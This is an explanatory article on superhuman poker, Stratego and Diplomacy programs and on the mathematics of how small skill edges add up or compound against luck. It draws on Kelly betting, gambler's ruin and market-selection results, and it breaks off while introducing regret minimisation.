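# What superhuman AI in poker, Stratego, Diplomacy and negotiation shows about how small advantages over humans compound

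## What is an edge in a game of luck and hidden information?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm note in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that the field's founding papers used poker as their example because no other popular game captures the problem of hidden information so well. Poker became a standard test for artificial intelligence for much the same reason. In January 2017 Libratus, a program Brown and Sandholm had built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. Researchers have since built strong programs for Stratego, a board wargame with concealed pieces, and Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances, and have tested AI systems as negotiators.

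In a game of luck and hidden information, a strong player's advantage in a single round can be tiny compared with the effect of luck. Over thousands of rounds, that advantage may decide nearly the whole result, it may stay modest, or the other players may find a way to cancel it. The outcome depends a good deal on the rules of the game.

### What the players cannot see

Chess is a game of perfect information because both players always see the whole position. A game has imperfect information when a player must act without knowing something relevant, such as an opponent's cards, pieces or simultaneous move.

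In poker, the hidden information comes from the deal. The version that matters most here is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players ("heads-up") can bet any amount up to their whole stack ("no-limit"), meaning the chips they have available for that hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on another poker program, describes the rules. A match consists of many short games, called hands. Before any cards are dealt, the dealer puts a forced bet, the small blind, into the pot, and the other player puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three shared cards are dealt face up, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting each time. A player facing a bet can fold, which surrenders the pot, call, which matches the bet, or raise it. If nobody folds, both players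 show their cards, and the best five-card combination of private and shared cards wins. The players swap the dealer's role after every hand.

A hold'em player can have any of 1,326 pairs of private cards. Stratego has far more hidden information. Each side arranges 40 pieces in secret, and the opponent sees where they stand but not what they are. Two pieces reveal their identities only when one attacks the other, and whoever captures the enemy flag wins. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible piece configurations above 10<sup>33</sup>. Stratego has no dice or cards, so its luck comes from the players, who must guess at what they cannot see and vary their own play at random to avoid becoming predictable. According to Sokota and colleagues, this is why competent players beat top players more often than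 they do in chess.

Diplomacy has no dice either, and every piece on its map of Europe is visible. The players talk in private, write their orders secretly and reveal them all at once, so a player has to commit an army before learning whether an ally will support it or attack it. In bargaining, neither side knows what a deal is worth to the other. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $6,000 for a car and a buyer would pay up to $8,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, but each has a reason to misstate their limit. *Libratus* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017), a short description of their program, lists negotiations and auctions among the real situations that fit the imperfect-information model.

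In a game with hidden information, the value of an action depends on how often a player takes it, whereas a strong chess move stays strong however often it is played. If a poker player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents soon learn to fold to every bet, and the hand earns almost nothing. The player therefore has to bluff sometimes, but bluffing all the time also loses money. A complete strategy gives the probability of each action, such as raising or folding, for every situation and hand.

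### Edge and luck

A player's edge is the average amount by which that player outscores an opponent per round, taken over all chance outcomes. Poker stakes range from pennies to thousands of dollars, so researchers measure the edge in units that do not depend on the stakes, usually thousandths of a big blind won per hand (mbb/hand). A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb/hand, giving up 1,000 when posting the big blind and 500 when posting the small one. Moravčík and colleagues write that professionals regard 50 mbb/hand as a sizable margin. With a big blind of $100, that is $5 a hand.

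The standard deviation is the typical size of the swings that luck causes around the average result. In a million simulated hands between two copies of the same program, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, measured a standard deviation of about 26 chips per hand, with a big blind of 2 chips. That is 13 big blinds, or $1,300 at the $100 table. The professional's $5 is about one part in 260 of it. (Their simulated players had stacks of 100 big blinds; the matches against professionals used 200.)

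A single hand shows why the better player often loses a round. Suppose the dealer is dealt a two and a seven of different suits. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in their main paper on Libratus, give this as the worst hand in the game, one to fold immediately because any other play loses more on average. Folding loses the small blind, or 500 mbb, which is as much as a professional with a 50 mbb/hand edge expects to win in ten hands. Even a flawless player loses that hand every time, while a beginner dealt two aces in the same seat will probably win.

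Luck can hide an edge for much longer than that. In late 2016 the poker program DeepStack played 3,000 hands against the professional Dmitry Lesnoy and lost by 87 mbb/hand, or about 260 big blinds in all. Yet after correcting for luck, the *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* estimate that the program was better than Lesnoy by 411 mbb/hand, give or take 138. The correction, which uses the method of Burch and colleagues, estimates how much each card and each of the program's own randomised choices helped or hurt, then subtracts the total from the score. It averages zero over all possible deals, so it favours neither side in the long run. Eleven professionals each completed 3,000 hands against DeepStack. The program finished behind three of them in chips, but the adjusted estimates put it ahead of all eleven.

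### Equilibrium strategies and exploitability

Most of the poker programs were built to approximate an equilibrium strategy and did not win by studying their opponents. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can beat such a strategy on average. The strategy is one player's part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by being the only one to switch.

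In rock-paper-scissors, a simple equilibrium strategy is to choose each of the three at random with equal probability. An opponent who always plays rock, or who has studied the player for years, breaks even against this strategy on average. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* states that a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This holds if the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in the favoured seat, as they do in heads-up poker by swapping the dealer. The player can still lose the next hand, or come out behind over the next thousand.

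In rock-paper-scissors, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy never gains an edge. In poker, an equilibrium strategy wins money from most mistakes, such as calling too often with weak cards, without trying to detect or punish them. Targeting an opponent's mistakes can earn more, but it means abandoning the equilibrium, which the opponent can exploit. For example, always playing paper beats someone who always plays rock, but it loses if they notice and switch to scissors.

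Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this ideal, as the average amount a perfectly informed opponent could win against it. Always playing rock has the highest possible exploitability, since paper beats it every time, yet it ties on average with the equilibrium. So a player's results against one opponent may reveal little about their exploitability. When two computer programs, Slumbot and Act1, played each other, they finished within 20 mbb/hand, a gap too small to show statistically which was better. Moravčík and colleagues then ran a procedure that uses a program's probabilities to search for profitable replies. It found ways to win at least 4,020 mbb/hand from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1, both more than four times what a player loses by folding every hand. The same procedure found no way to profit against DeepStack, although it searches only a limited set of replies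 and so cannot prove that none exists. By 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta had computed a strategy for limit hold'em, a smaller game with fixed bet sizes, that a perfect opponent could beat by only about 1 mbb/hand.

The guarantee does not hold with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each work out a different equilibrium and take their own spot in it, two may end up side by side, even though all three calculated correctly. Two opponents can also agree to act together, which is central to Diplomacy, and no strategy guarantees that a player won't lose to them.

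This guarantee also fails for two players if they have some interests in common. Suppose two people each write down a share of $100, and each gets that amount if the two add up to no more than $100. Otherwise, both get nothing. Demands of $50 and $50 form an equilibrium, and so do $70 and $30. If one person writes $70 and the other writes $50, each is following an equilibrium strategy, but both get nothing. Bargaining has this structure, so a negotiator cannot be "unbeatable" in the sense that a heads-up poker player can.

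A program can still play well without the guarantee. Pluribus, described in Brown and Sandholm's multiplayer paper, beat professionals at six-player poker. Its designers had no theorem showing that it would, and they relied on the results as evidence of its strength.

### Adding up and compounding

An edge can build a lead by accumulation or by compounding. A lead accumulates when every round has the same stakes, so gains only add up. It compounds when past gains raise the stakes of the next round or help the player play it more strongly. A player who starts with $1,000 and wins $10 a round has $2,000 after a hundred rounds. A player who wins 1 percent of current holdings each round has about $2,700, and the gap keeps widening after that.

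Gains can compound within a game of Stratego or Diplomacy. A Stratego player who wins a battle faces one fewer enemy piece for the rest of the game, and a Diplomacy player who captures the right provinces can raise more armies to capture others. These gains don't carry over to the next game.

The Libratus match, the best-known contest between professionals and a poker program, ruled out compounding between hands. Brown and Sandholm specify that each player started every hand with $20,000. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) describes the same stacks as standard in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, so the convention was already established in research. Moravčík and colleagues explain that stacks are reset to make each hand an independent sample of the same game. A professional who lost an entire stack on one hand began the next with a full one,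 and the loss went onto a running score. In an ordinary tournament, chips carry over, and a player who has lost most of them can no longer win a large pot.

Libratus became stronger during the match. Each night it computed replies to some of the bet sizes that the professionals had used most that day. These improvements depended on data about their betting, not on the program's winnings, so a losing program could have made them too. The lead grew only because the results of each hand added up. The match is therefore good evidence about the size of an edge, but not about what happens when winners can reinvest.

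### When is a program superhuman?

A system is superhuman at a game if it beats the best humans over enough play to rule out luck. In 2015 a team of professionals beat Claudico, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, by 91 mbb/hand over 80,000 hands. Poker players considered that a huge margin, but Burch and colleagues place the result only on the edge of statistical significance. For the Libratus match, the organisers raised the number of hands to 120,000. They also mirrored the cards, so that a deal that favoured the program against one professional favoured another professional against the program (Spice, 2017, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*).

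DeepStack beat a pool of 33 professionals by a margin that luck cannot explain, but Brown and Sandholm object that its opponents did not specialize in the heads-up game. Its own designers called it "expert-level". DeepNash, a Stratego program from Google DeepMind, also falls short of the definition of superhuman. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports a "human expert level" and a place among the top three on a large online platform. Ataraxos, a later Stratego program by Sokota and colleagues, has a better claim to be superhuman because it won a 20-game series against the most decorated Stratego player of all time.

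Researchers now also use the word "superhuman" for programs that play less familiar games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) applies it to a program that beat the two strongest human players of an online strategy game 189–67 and 32–18. Luck is very unlikely to explain the longer series. The shorter one would be weak evidence by itself, because a given player would win at least 32 of 50 games against an equal opponent about once in thirty attempts.

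A long series also gives the human time to look for a weakness. Sokota and colleagues spread their games over three weeks partly for this reason, and told their opponent that the program would not adapt to him. Programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II had beaten top players before 2019, but Brown and Sandholm report that people learned to win as they gained experience against them. Brown and Sandholm suspect that the programs were exploitable because their training methods did not guarantee reaching an equilibrium.

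## How fast does a small edge grow?

When every round has the same stakes, a better player's average lead grows faster than the swings of luck around it. Suppose one player outscores another by an average of μ per round, with a standard deviation of σ. After n rounds, the average lead is nμ. The swings grow more slowly because good and bad rounds partly cancel. If the rounds are independent, their variances add up to nσ², so the standard deviation of the total lead is σ√n. Going from one round to a hundred multiplies the average lead by 100 and the typical swing by only 10.

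Dividing the average lead by the typical swing gives μ√n/σ, the number of standard deviations between the average result and a tie. Over many rounds the total follows a bell curve, so the chance that the better player is ahead is Φ(μ√n/σ). Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(1) is 84 percent and Φ(2) is 98 percent.

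With the professional's edge of 50 mbb/hand, or 0.05 big blinds, and a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, chosen as a round figure, the better player has only a 56 percent chance of being ahead after 1,000 hands. That chance rises to 69 percent after 10,000 hands and 84 percent after 40,000. It reaches 98 percent after 160,000 hands, when the average lead of 8,000 big blinds is twice the standard deviation of 4,000. With the standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand that Burch and colleagues measured in their simulation, reaching 98 percent takes about 270,000 hands.

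By the same arithmetic, luck leaves an uncertainty of about 46 mbb/hand in the average over a match as long as the one against Claudico. That is half the professionals' winning margin, so their win was only borderline evidence.

Because the effect of an edge grows with the square root of the number of rounds, a player with half the edge needs four times as many rounds to have the same chance of finishing ahead. An edge that is large compared with luck shows up quickly. If a player gains an average of 0.1 standard deviations on each decision, twenty times the poker player's ratio, that player comes out ahead on about 54 percent of single decisions. The same player wins about 92 percent of games of 200 such decisions, so someone who saw only the final scores would think the players were far apart in skill.

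This all assumes the rounds are independent. If the same error affects many rounds at once, as it could when copies of one AI system act in parallel, good and bad luck don't average out across those rounds, and the lead is less certain than the formula implies.

### Playing until one side is broke

A running score can fall below zero, but a player who runs out of money has to stop. In the problem known as gambler's ruin, two players bet one unit per round until one of them has everything. *Gambler's ruin*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Leeds, solves it by looking one round ahead. If a player wins each round with probability p and loses with probability q, the chance of ruin from 10 units equals p times the chance from 11 units plus q times the chance from 9. The same relation holds at every other level between nothing and everything. The chance of ruin is 1 for a player with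 nothing and 0 for a player with everything, and these two values determine the chance at every level in between.

If ρ is q/p, a is the player's starting money and m is the total on the table, the player's chance of ruin is (ρ<sup>a</sup> − ρ<sup>m</sup>)/(1 − ρ<sup>m</sup>). For a player who wins 51 percent of rounds, ρ is about 0.961. If each side starts with 100 units, that player has a 1.8 percent chance of ruin and so takes everything about 98 percent of the time.

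The better player gains 100 units in 98.2 percent of contests and loses 100 in the rest, an average gain of about 96 units per contest. That player gains an average of 0.02 units per round, so the average contest lasts about 4,800 rounds.

The outcome is more certain when each player can lose more bets before going broke. With only 10 units each, the 51 percent player wins everything 60 percent of the time, after about 100 rounds. If both stake everything on one bet, that chance falls to 51 percent. *The Gambler's Ruin* (Norton, 2022) shows why the weaker side does better with fewer, larger bets, using American roulette, where a bet on red wins 18 times in 38. A gambler who tries to turn 50 units into 100 by betting one at a time is ruined with a probability of 99.5 percent. One who stakes all 50 at once fails only 52.6 percent of the time, because the gambler faces the house's edge only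 once.

An edge can also make up for having less money than an opponent, provided the better player has enough to survive early losses. In a fair game, a player who starts with 100 units against an opponent's 900 goes broke 90 percent of the time. Winning 51 percent of rounds instead of 50 cuts that risk to 1.8 percent, almost the same as against an opponent who also starts with 100 units. Nearly all the risk comes at the beginning, when a run of bad luck could use up the 100 units. The opponent's extra money mostly makes the contest longer, in this case about 44,000 rounds. A player with the same edge who starts with only 10 of the 200 units in play still goes broke two times in three.

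### Betting in proportion to wealth

In both settings the stakes stay the same, so the lead adds up but does not compound. John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, worked out what happens when a gambler can reinvest winnings in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before other people know them, and can still bet at even odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything each time and will double the money with every game. Kelly also considered a wire that is sometimes wrong.

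Betting everything still gives the highest average wealth, but it is a terrible plan because almost everyone who follows it ends up with nothing. At 51 percent accuracy, ten such bets multiply the average by 1.22. That average comes entirely from the roughly one gambler in 840 who wins all ten and has 1,024 times the starting sum.

Kelly therefore had the gambler stake a fixed fraction f of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Since repeated multiplication is awkward, the natural measure of progress is the logarithm of wealth, which adds up from round to round. Its average growth per round is

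g = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f).

This is largest when f equals p − q, the gambler's average gain per unit staked. A bettor who wins 51 percent of the time should stake 2 percent of current wealth, and one who wins 55 percent of the time should stake 10 percent.

For small stakes, g is close to (p − q)f − f²/2. The subtracted term is the growth lost to swings. For example, a gain of 10 percent followed by a loss of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the original sum. Setting f to p − q makes the growth rate about (p − q)²/2. It rises with the square of the edge because a larger edge earns more on each unit staked and also justifies a larger stake.

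A bettor who wins 51 percent of rounds typically takes about 3,470 rounds to double the money. Thorp (2006) calculates in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* that a 53 percent bettor takes about 385. At 55 percent it takes about 140. The edge at 55 percent is five times the edge at 51 percent, and the money grows 25 times as fast. Thorp also calculates that if the 53 percent bettor stakes more than about 12 percent of wealth each time, twice the best fraction, wealth eventually shrinks toward zero despite the edge.

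Those doubling times are for the median bettor, and half of all bettors do worse. Thorp puts the chance that a 51 percent bettor has doubled the money at some point within 10,000 rounds at 92 percent. After all 10,000 rounds, the median bettor has about 7.4 times the starting sum, but about one in six has less than at the start. With fixed stakes, only about one in 44 would be behind. Reinvestment makes the typical lead much larger, but a bettor who uses Kelly's fraction needs four times as many rounds as a fixed-stakes bettor to be equally sure of being ahead.

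Kelly says this holds only if the gambler can reinvest profits and choose how much to bet. In his counterexample, the gambler's wife allows a bet of one dollar a week and no reinvestment. The gambler should then pick the bet with the highest average return each week. The researchers who reset the stacks after every poker hand put their players in the same position.

### When better forecasters take the wealth

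Kelly's gambler bets at odds that someone else has set, but in a market the traders' own money sets the prices. Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that, under certain conditions, wealth in a market moves toward the traders whose beliefs are most accurate.

Their draft from the same year, *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), works through a simple case. In each period either A or B happens, with fixed probabilities, and traders can buy one asset that pays if A happens and another that pays if B does. Each trader divides their investment between the assets in proportion to how likely they think each outcome is, as Kelly's gambler does when there are several outcomes. The price of each asset is then the average of the traders' probability estimates for that outcome, weighted by their wealth.

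Suppose the true chance of A is 60 percent. One trader believes this, and another believes it is 50 percent. Whenever A happens, the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's is multiplied by 0.60/0.50, or 1.2. Whenever B happens, it is multiplied by 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. Because A is more common, the ratio typically doubles every 34 periods or so, and the accurate trader ends up with nearly all the wealth. If the second trader believed 59 percent instead, the doubling would take about 3,300 periods. With an error one tenth as large, the ratio grows about a hundredth as fast, because its growth rate depends roughly on the square of the error, as in Kelly's result.

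As the accurate trader gets richer, the price moves toward that trader's estimate, leaving less to win. When the two traders have equal wealth, the price of A reflects a 55 percent chance, and the accurate trader's share of the market grows by about 0.5 percent per period. When the accurate trader holds nine tenths of the wealth, the price reflects a 59 percent chance, and the share grows by only about 0.02 percent per period.

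In this example, if no trader's estimate is right, the least mistaken trader still takes over the market, even if their error is large. The price then settles at that trader's wrong estimate.

The proof requires complete markets, where traders can buy and sell claims on every possible outcome, and total resources that do not grow without limit. The traders must also be equally patient, because saving more can outweigh forecasting worse. In the example, a trader who invests 97 percent of wealth each period and consumes the rest will eventually overtake one who invests 95 percent, even if the thriftier trader puts the probability at 50 percent and the other correctly puts it at 60.

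When markets are incomplete, the result can fail altogether. Blume and Easley describe a case in which an overoptimistic trader comes to dominate the market because optimism leads the trader to save too much. So the theorem identifies a force that moves wealth toward traders with more accurate beliefs, but other forces can be stronger, and how often they are in real trading is an empirical question.

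### Leads that feed themselves and leads that shrink

For Kelly's gambler, being rich is no help without an edge. In many games it is. A player who is ahead has more pieces or more armies, and wins more in the next round even when playing no better than the opponent. A simple model of this has the lead x change in each round according to

x → (1 + r)x + μ + luck.

Here r is the rate at which an existing lead produces further lead, μ is the edge, as before, and σ is the standard deviation of the luck. When r is zero, this is the game with fixed stakes.

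A point gained in the first round has the whole game in which to grow, while a point gained in the last has no time at all. Relative to the final scale of the game, a gain in round t therefore carries a weight of 1/(1 + r)<sup>t</sup>. Over a long game these weights add up to 1/r, so the edge contributes μ/r in total. Luck adds up through its squares, and the squared weights sum to about 1/(2r), which gives a standard deviation of σ/√(2r). Dividing the edge's contribution by that of luck gives

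(μ/σ)√(2/r).

When leads compound, the ratio of skill to luck levels off instead of rising indefinitely as it does at fixed stakes, because a lead gained by luck grows at the same rate as one gained by skill. However long the game lasts, the result is only as reliable as about 2/r rounds at fixed stakes. If leads grow by 1 percent per round, that is 200 rounds, and a player with an edge of 0.1 standard deviations per round wins about 92 percent of the time. If they grow by 5 percent, it is about 40 rounds, and the same player wins only 74 percent of the time.

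Other games pull the leader back. Rivals may unite against whoever is ahead, or the rules may handicap the winner. If a fraction k of the lead disappears in each round, the model becomes

x → (1 − k)x + μ + luck.

If each round adds an average edge of μ and removes a fraction k of the current lead x, the average lead stops growing when kx equals μ, so it settles around μ/k. With an edge of 0.1 units and a loss of 1 percent per round, the average lead never passes 10 units.

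The table compares the three models for an edge of 0.1, luck of one unit per round, and rates r and k of 1 percent.

| | Average lead after 200 rounds | Chance of being ahead | Average lead after 500 rounds | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stakes | 20 | 92% | 50 | 99% |
| Lead feeds itself | 63 | 89% | 1,440 | 92% |
| Lead shrinks | 8.7 | 89% | 9.9 | 92% |

The chances in the lower two rows are the same to the nearest percent, although one lead is enormous and the other is small. When a lead adds to itself, the effect of luck in early rounds never fades. When a lead shrinks, that effect does fade, but so do the gains from skill, and only about the last hundred rounds matter much. In both cases, the better player's chance of being ahead stops rising. If both effects are present in the same game, only the difference between r and k matters.

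The models give different results when the better player starts behind. At fixed stakes, a player with an edge of 0.1 who starts 10 units behind catches up in 100 rounds on average. In the model where leads shrink, the player catches up sooner. If leads instead grow by 1 percent per round, a deficit of 10 units grows by 0.1 per round, which exactly offsets the edge, so the better player stays 10 units behind on average. If the player starts further behind than that, the gap widens. A strong player who joins such a game late can therefore lose to a weaker player who started earlier.

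Both models are simplifications. Real leads cannot grow forever, and a lead may tend to grow early in a game and shrink later. Kelly noticed another limit in racetrack betting, where the track pays winners out of the pooled bets. A bettor who keeps backing a horse with generous odds will drive those odds down, so the bettor's own success shrinks the edge. Kelly suspected that the stock market works much the same way.

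### What the records of human players show

Two groups of economists have measured how much skill matters among ordinary players. Their work addresses a legal question, because many countries regulate games of chance more strictly than games of skill.

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, started from the Elo system used to rate chess players. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. If a game is mostly luck, even the best players win only slightly more than half the time, and the ratings bunch together. The study used more than four million online games, according to Heidelberg University's press release *Skat and Poker* (2020). The ratings had a standard deviation of over 170 points in chess but no more than 30 in poker and in skat, a German card game.

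To model a game that is half luck, the economists replaced every second chess result with a coin toss, and the spread fell to 45. Poker's spread was even lower. They estimate that poker involves about as much skill as chess in which coin flips decide three quarters of the results.

That makes a single game of poker mainly a matter of chance, but the √n law predicts that skill matters more over a longer series. On the usual chess scale, a player with a 30-point advantage wins about 54 percent of games and should come out ahead over 100 games a little under 80 percent of the time. Heidelberg University reports in a press release that a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent is "75 per cent more likely" to have won more games than the opponent after about 100. Taken literally, that means odds of 1.75 to 1, or a 64 percent chance. The calculation fits better if the press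 release means a 75 percent chance.

Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, asked how many hands it takes for skill to outweigh luck. They bought records of 76.9 million hands of no-limit hold'em that more than 600,000 people had played for real money on one website over twelve months. They ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months. Then they randomly drew hands that the best and worst 1 percent played in the next six months and compared the two groups' winnings. Using later hands kept them from mistaking luck in the first six months for skill.

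They set the threshold at the point where the better group is ahead 75 percent of the time. They reasoned that if skill settles half of all comparisons and a coin toss settles the other half, the more skilled side wins all of the first half and half of the second. The better group reached the threshold after 1,471 hands. When the groups were the best and worst tenths of players, it took 6,512 hands.

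At 60 to 80 hands an hour, 1,500 hands take about 19 to 25 hours at a single table. At the same pace, the professional with an edge of 50 mbb/hand would need 2,000 to 2,700 hours to play 160,000 hands. The 1,500-hand figure is lower mostly because the edge was larger, with the best and worst 1 percent 212 mbb/hand apart. It also required only 75 percent confidence instead of 98.

The better group trailed 47 percent of the time after 10 hands, 43 percent after 100, 29 percent after 1,000 and 4 percent after 10,000. The √n formula, fitted only to the point at 1,471 hands, predicts 48, 43, 29 and 4 percent. This close agreement is partly expected, because the simulation drew each hand independently, as the formula assumes. Potter van Loon and colleagues acknowledge that real hands may be linked, for example if a player loses heavily and then plays badly, and that skill might then take longer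 to show. But the two groups rarely sat at the same tables, and skill would probably show sooner if they played each other directly.

Most players in the data appear in far fewer than 1,471 hands. The median is 71, and 59 percent appear in fewer than 100, though some of them probably also played at stakes outside these records. Over so few hands, their results were nearly all luck. The most active 1 percent took part in more than half of all hands dealt to players, and one person played about 765,000.

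The website also takes a commission from most pots, so a player has to be better than the table by more than the commission to make money. The commission reduced the share of players who were ahead from 37.5 percent to 32 percent. In the formulas above, μ has to be the edge after costs, and those costs may cancel out a small edge.

Potter van Loon and colleagues also tested whether the skill gap itself widens, by comparing players' results in the two halves of the year and correcting for the noise that luck adds to both. Skill differences stayed close to constant when they compared equal numbers of hands for everyone. Without that restriction, the gap seemed to grow by about 39 percent, but players who lose early may run out of money and stop, which leaves their bad results with no later hands to dilute them.

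Few players used their winnings to move up to higher stakes either, at least among the three levels in the data. Players played 96 percent of their hands at the level they used most. Those who do move up tend to meet stronger opponents, which reduces their edge.

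## How large was the machines' edge in poker, and where did it come from?

Between 2015 and 2019, professionals played enough no-limit hold'em against four research programs to give a usable estimate of each program's edge. The table shows the results in mbb/hand from the program's side, with one standard error, the typical error that luck leaves in an average. The last column shows the results corrected for luck with AIVAT, a method that Burch and colleagues developed.

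| Match | Hands | Edge in chips | Edge after AIVAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico against four specialists, 2015 | 80,000 | −92 ± about 50 | not used |
| DeepStack against 33 professionals, 2016 | 44,852 | 492 ± 112 | 486 ± 20 |
| Libratus against four specialists, 2017 | 120,000 | 147 ± about 40 | not used |
| One Pluribus with five professionals, 2019 | 10,000 | −70 ± 88 | 48 ± 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus with one professional, 2019 | 10,000 | – | 32 ± 15 |

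The errors for Claudico and Libratus follow from the significance levels that their designers reported.

Claudico lost to Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, who together finished 732,713 chips ahead, with a big blind of 100 chips. Ganzfried (2015), one of the program's three designers, writes in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the result was statistically significant at the 90 percent level but not at the 95 percent level. For comparison, he cites two 15,000-hand challenge matches between professionals, in which Kim beat Nick Frame by 139 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand) and Polk beat Ben Sulsky by 247. The standard error in matches that short could easily be nearly 200 mbb/hand, so luck may account for much of both margins.

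DeepStack has the largest edge in the table, partly because it faced opponents of varying skill. Against the eleven professionals who finished their 3,000 hands, its adjusted edge was 394 mbb/hand, ranging from 70 against the strongest to about 1,000 against the weakest. The edge was statistically significant against ten of them. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, point out that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the earlier top programs.

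DeepStack also played 28 matches in which chips carried over from hand to hand until one player had them all, winning 14 and losing 14. After correcting for luck, Burch and colleagues estimate that it had a 59 percent chance of winning such a match, plus or minus 2 points. That is modest for a program with such a large edge per hand. A likely reason is that players can bet all their chips on one hand, so a few large bets may decide the match.

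Libratus's win is the most convincing heads-up result. Kim and Les returned, joined by Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay, to play for 20 days and split $200,000 according to their scores. The program finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Brown and Sandholm put the chance of such a result without a real edge at 0.0002. Their calculation treats the hands as independent, which is not quite right, since both sides changed their play during the match. Even so, a margin of nearly four standard errors allows for considerable error from that assumption.

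If luck moved the raw chip counts as much as it did in DeepStack's match, a professional losing 147 mbb/hand had about a 40 percent chance of finishing a day of 1,500 hands ahead. Over the 30,000 hands that each professional played, the chance of finishing ahead fell to about one in seven, and all four finished behind.

Pluribus is harder to judge. In one experiment, a single copy of the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals drawn from a pool of thirteen, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies. Brown and Sandholm report p-values of 0.028 for the first experiment and 0.014 for the second, the chances that a program with no edge would do at least this well. Both come from one-sided tests. A two-sided test, which also allows for the program being worse, would double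 both values, and the first would then miss the usual 5 percent threshold, though the two experiments together are better evidence than either alone.

Pluribus lost chips in the experiment with five professionals. Kim and Sandholm (2026) report its raw score as −70 mbb/hand in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. The claim that Pluribus outplayed the professionals depends entirely on correcting the score for luck.

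### Taking luck out of the score

The simplest correction is to mirror the cards, which the organisers also did at the Claudico match. In Ganzfried's example, one professional has two aces against the program's two kings and wins $5,000. In another room, a partner has the kings against the program's aces and loses $10,000. The human in the first room seems to have played well, but the program finished $5,000 ahead over both rooms.

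Mirrored cards cancel the luck of who gets the better hand, but not the luck in the betting. The same cards can produce a small pot in one room and a pot of 400 big blinds in the other. Even with mirroring, the standard error at the Claudico match was around 50 mbb/hand.

AIVAT corrects for each random event separately. Suppose one card is still to come, and the program wins 100 chips on a quarter of the possible cards and loses 20 on the rest. The position is worth 10 chips on average. AIVAT removes the luck of the draw by subtracting 90 chips from the program's score if a winning card comes and adding 30 if a losing card comes, so the adjusted score is 10 either way.

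This requires an estimate of what each outcome is worth, and that estimate can be wrong. Suppose the method values the winning card at only 60 chips. The four cards are then worth 0 on average, so the method subtracts 60 after a win and adds 20 after a loss. The adjusted score is 40 after a win and 0 after a loss, which still averages 10 because the win comes one time in four. A poor estimate removes less of the luck but does not favour either side.

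A program's own choices are also partly random. If it bluffs with a certain hand 30 percent of the time, whether it bluffs this time is luck too, and AIVAT corrects for that using the program's known probabilities. AIVAT also averages over all the private cards with which the program might have played the same way, because the opponent could not see them and would have acted identically. Nobody can list a human's probabilities, so the luck in the human's choices stays in the score.

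In the simulation by Burch and colleagues, correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation by 18 percent, and the full method by 69 percent. In the match against professionals, the reduction was 85 percent with DeepStack's more accurate estimates of what each position was worth, so 44 times fewer hands gave the same precision. Without the correction, luck would have hidden most of the individual results.

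Kim and Sandholm showed that the method can be abused by choosing the value estimates after seeing the results. Using the published Pluribus hands, they found one set of estimates that made all fourteen players appear to be winning more than 2,000 mbb/hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other sets, they could make any player they chose appear to be a clear winner or a clear loser. Researchers therefore have to choose the estimates before the match.

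Kim and Sandholm say the original Pluribus result was correct and that they know of no study that broke this rule. But Sandholm helped design Pluribus, so this is not an outside check. The published hands don't include the program's probabilities, and the best correction Kim and Sandholm could make without them gave −22 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 75. That is compatible with both the original estimate of 48 and no edge.

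### How a program learns from regret

All four programs relied on counterfactual regret minimisation, a method of self-play. A small invented game, adapted from one Ganzfried describes, shows how it works.

In a simplified poker game, a bettor and a caller compete for a $100 pot. The bettor is equally likely to have a winner or a loser, and the caller has a hand that beats only the loser. The bettor can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet $100, in which case the caller can fold or call. If the caller folds, the bettor gains the $100 pot. If the caller calls, the bettor gains $200 with a winner and loses $100 with a loser.

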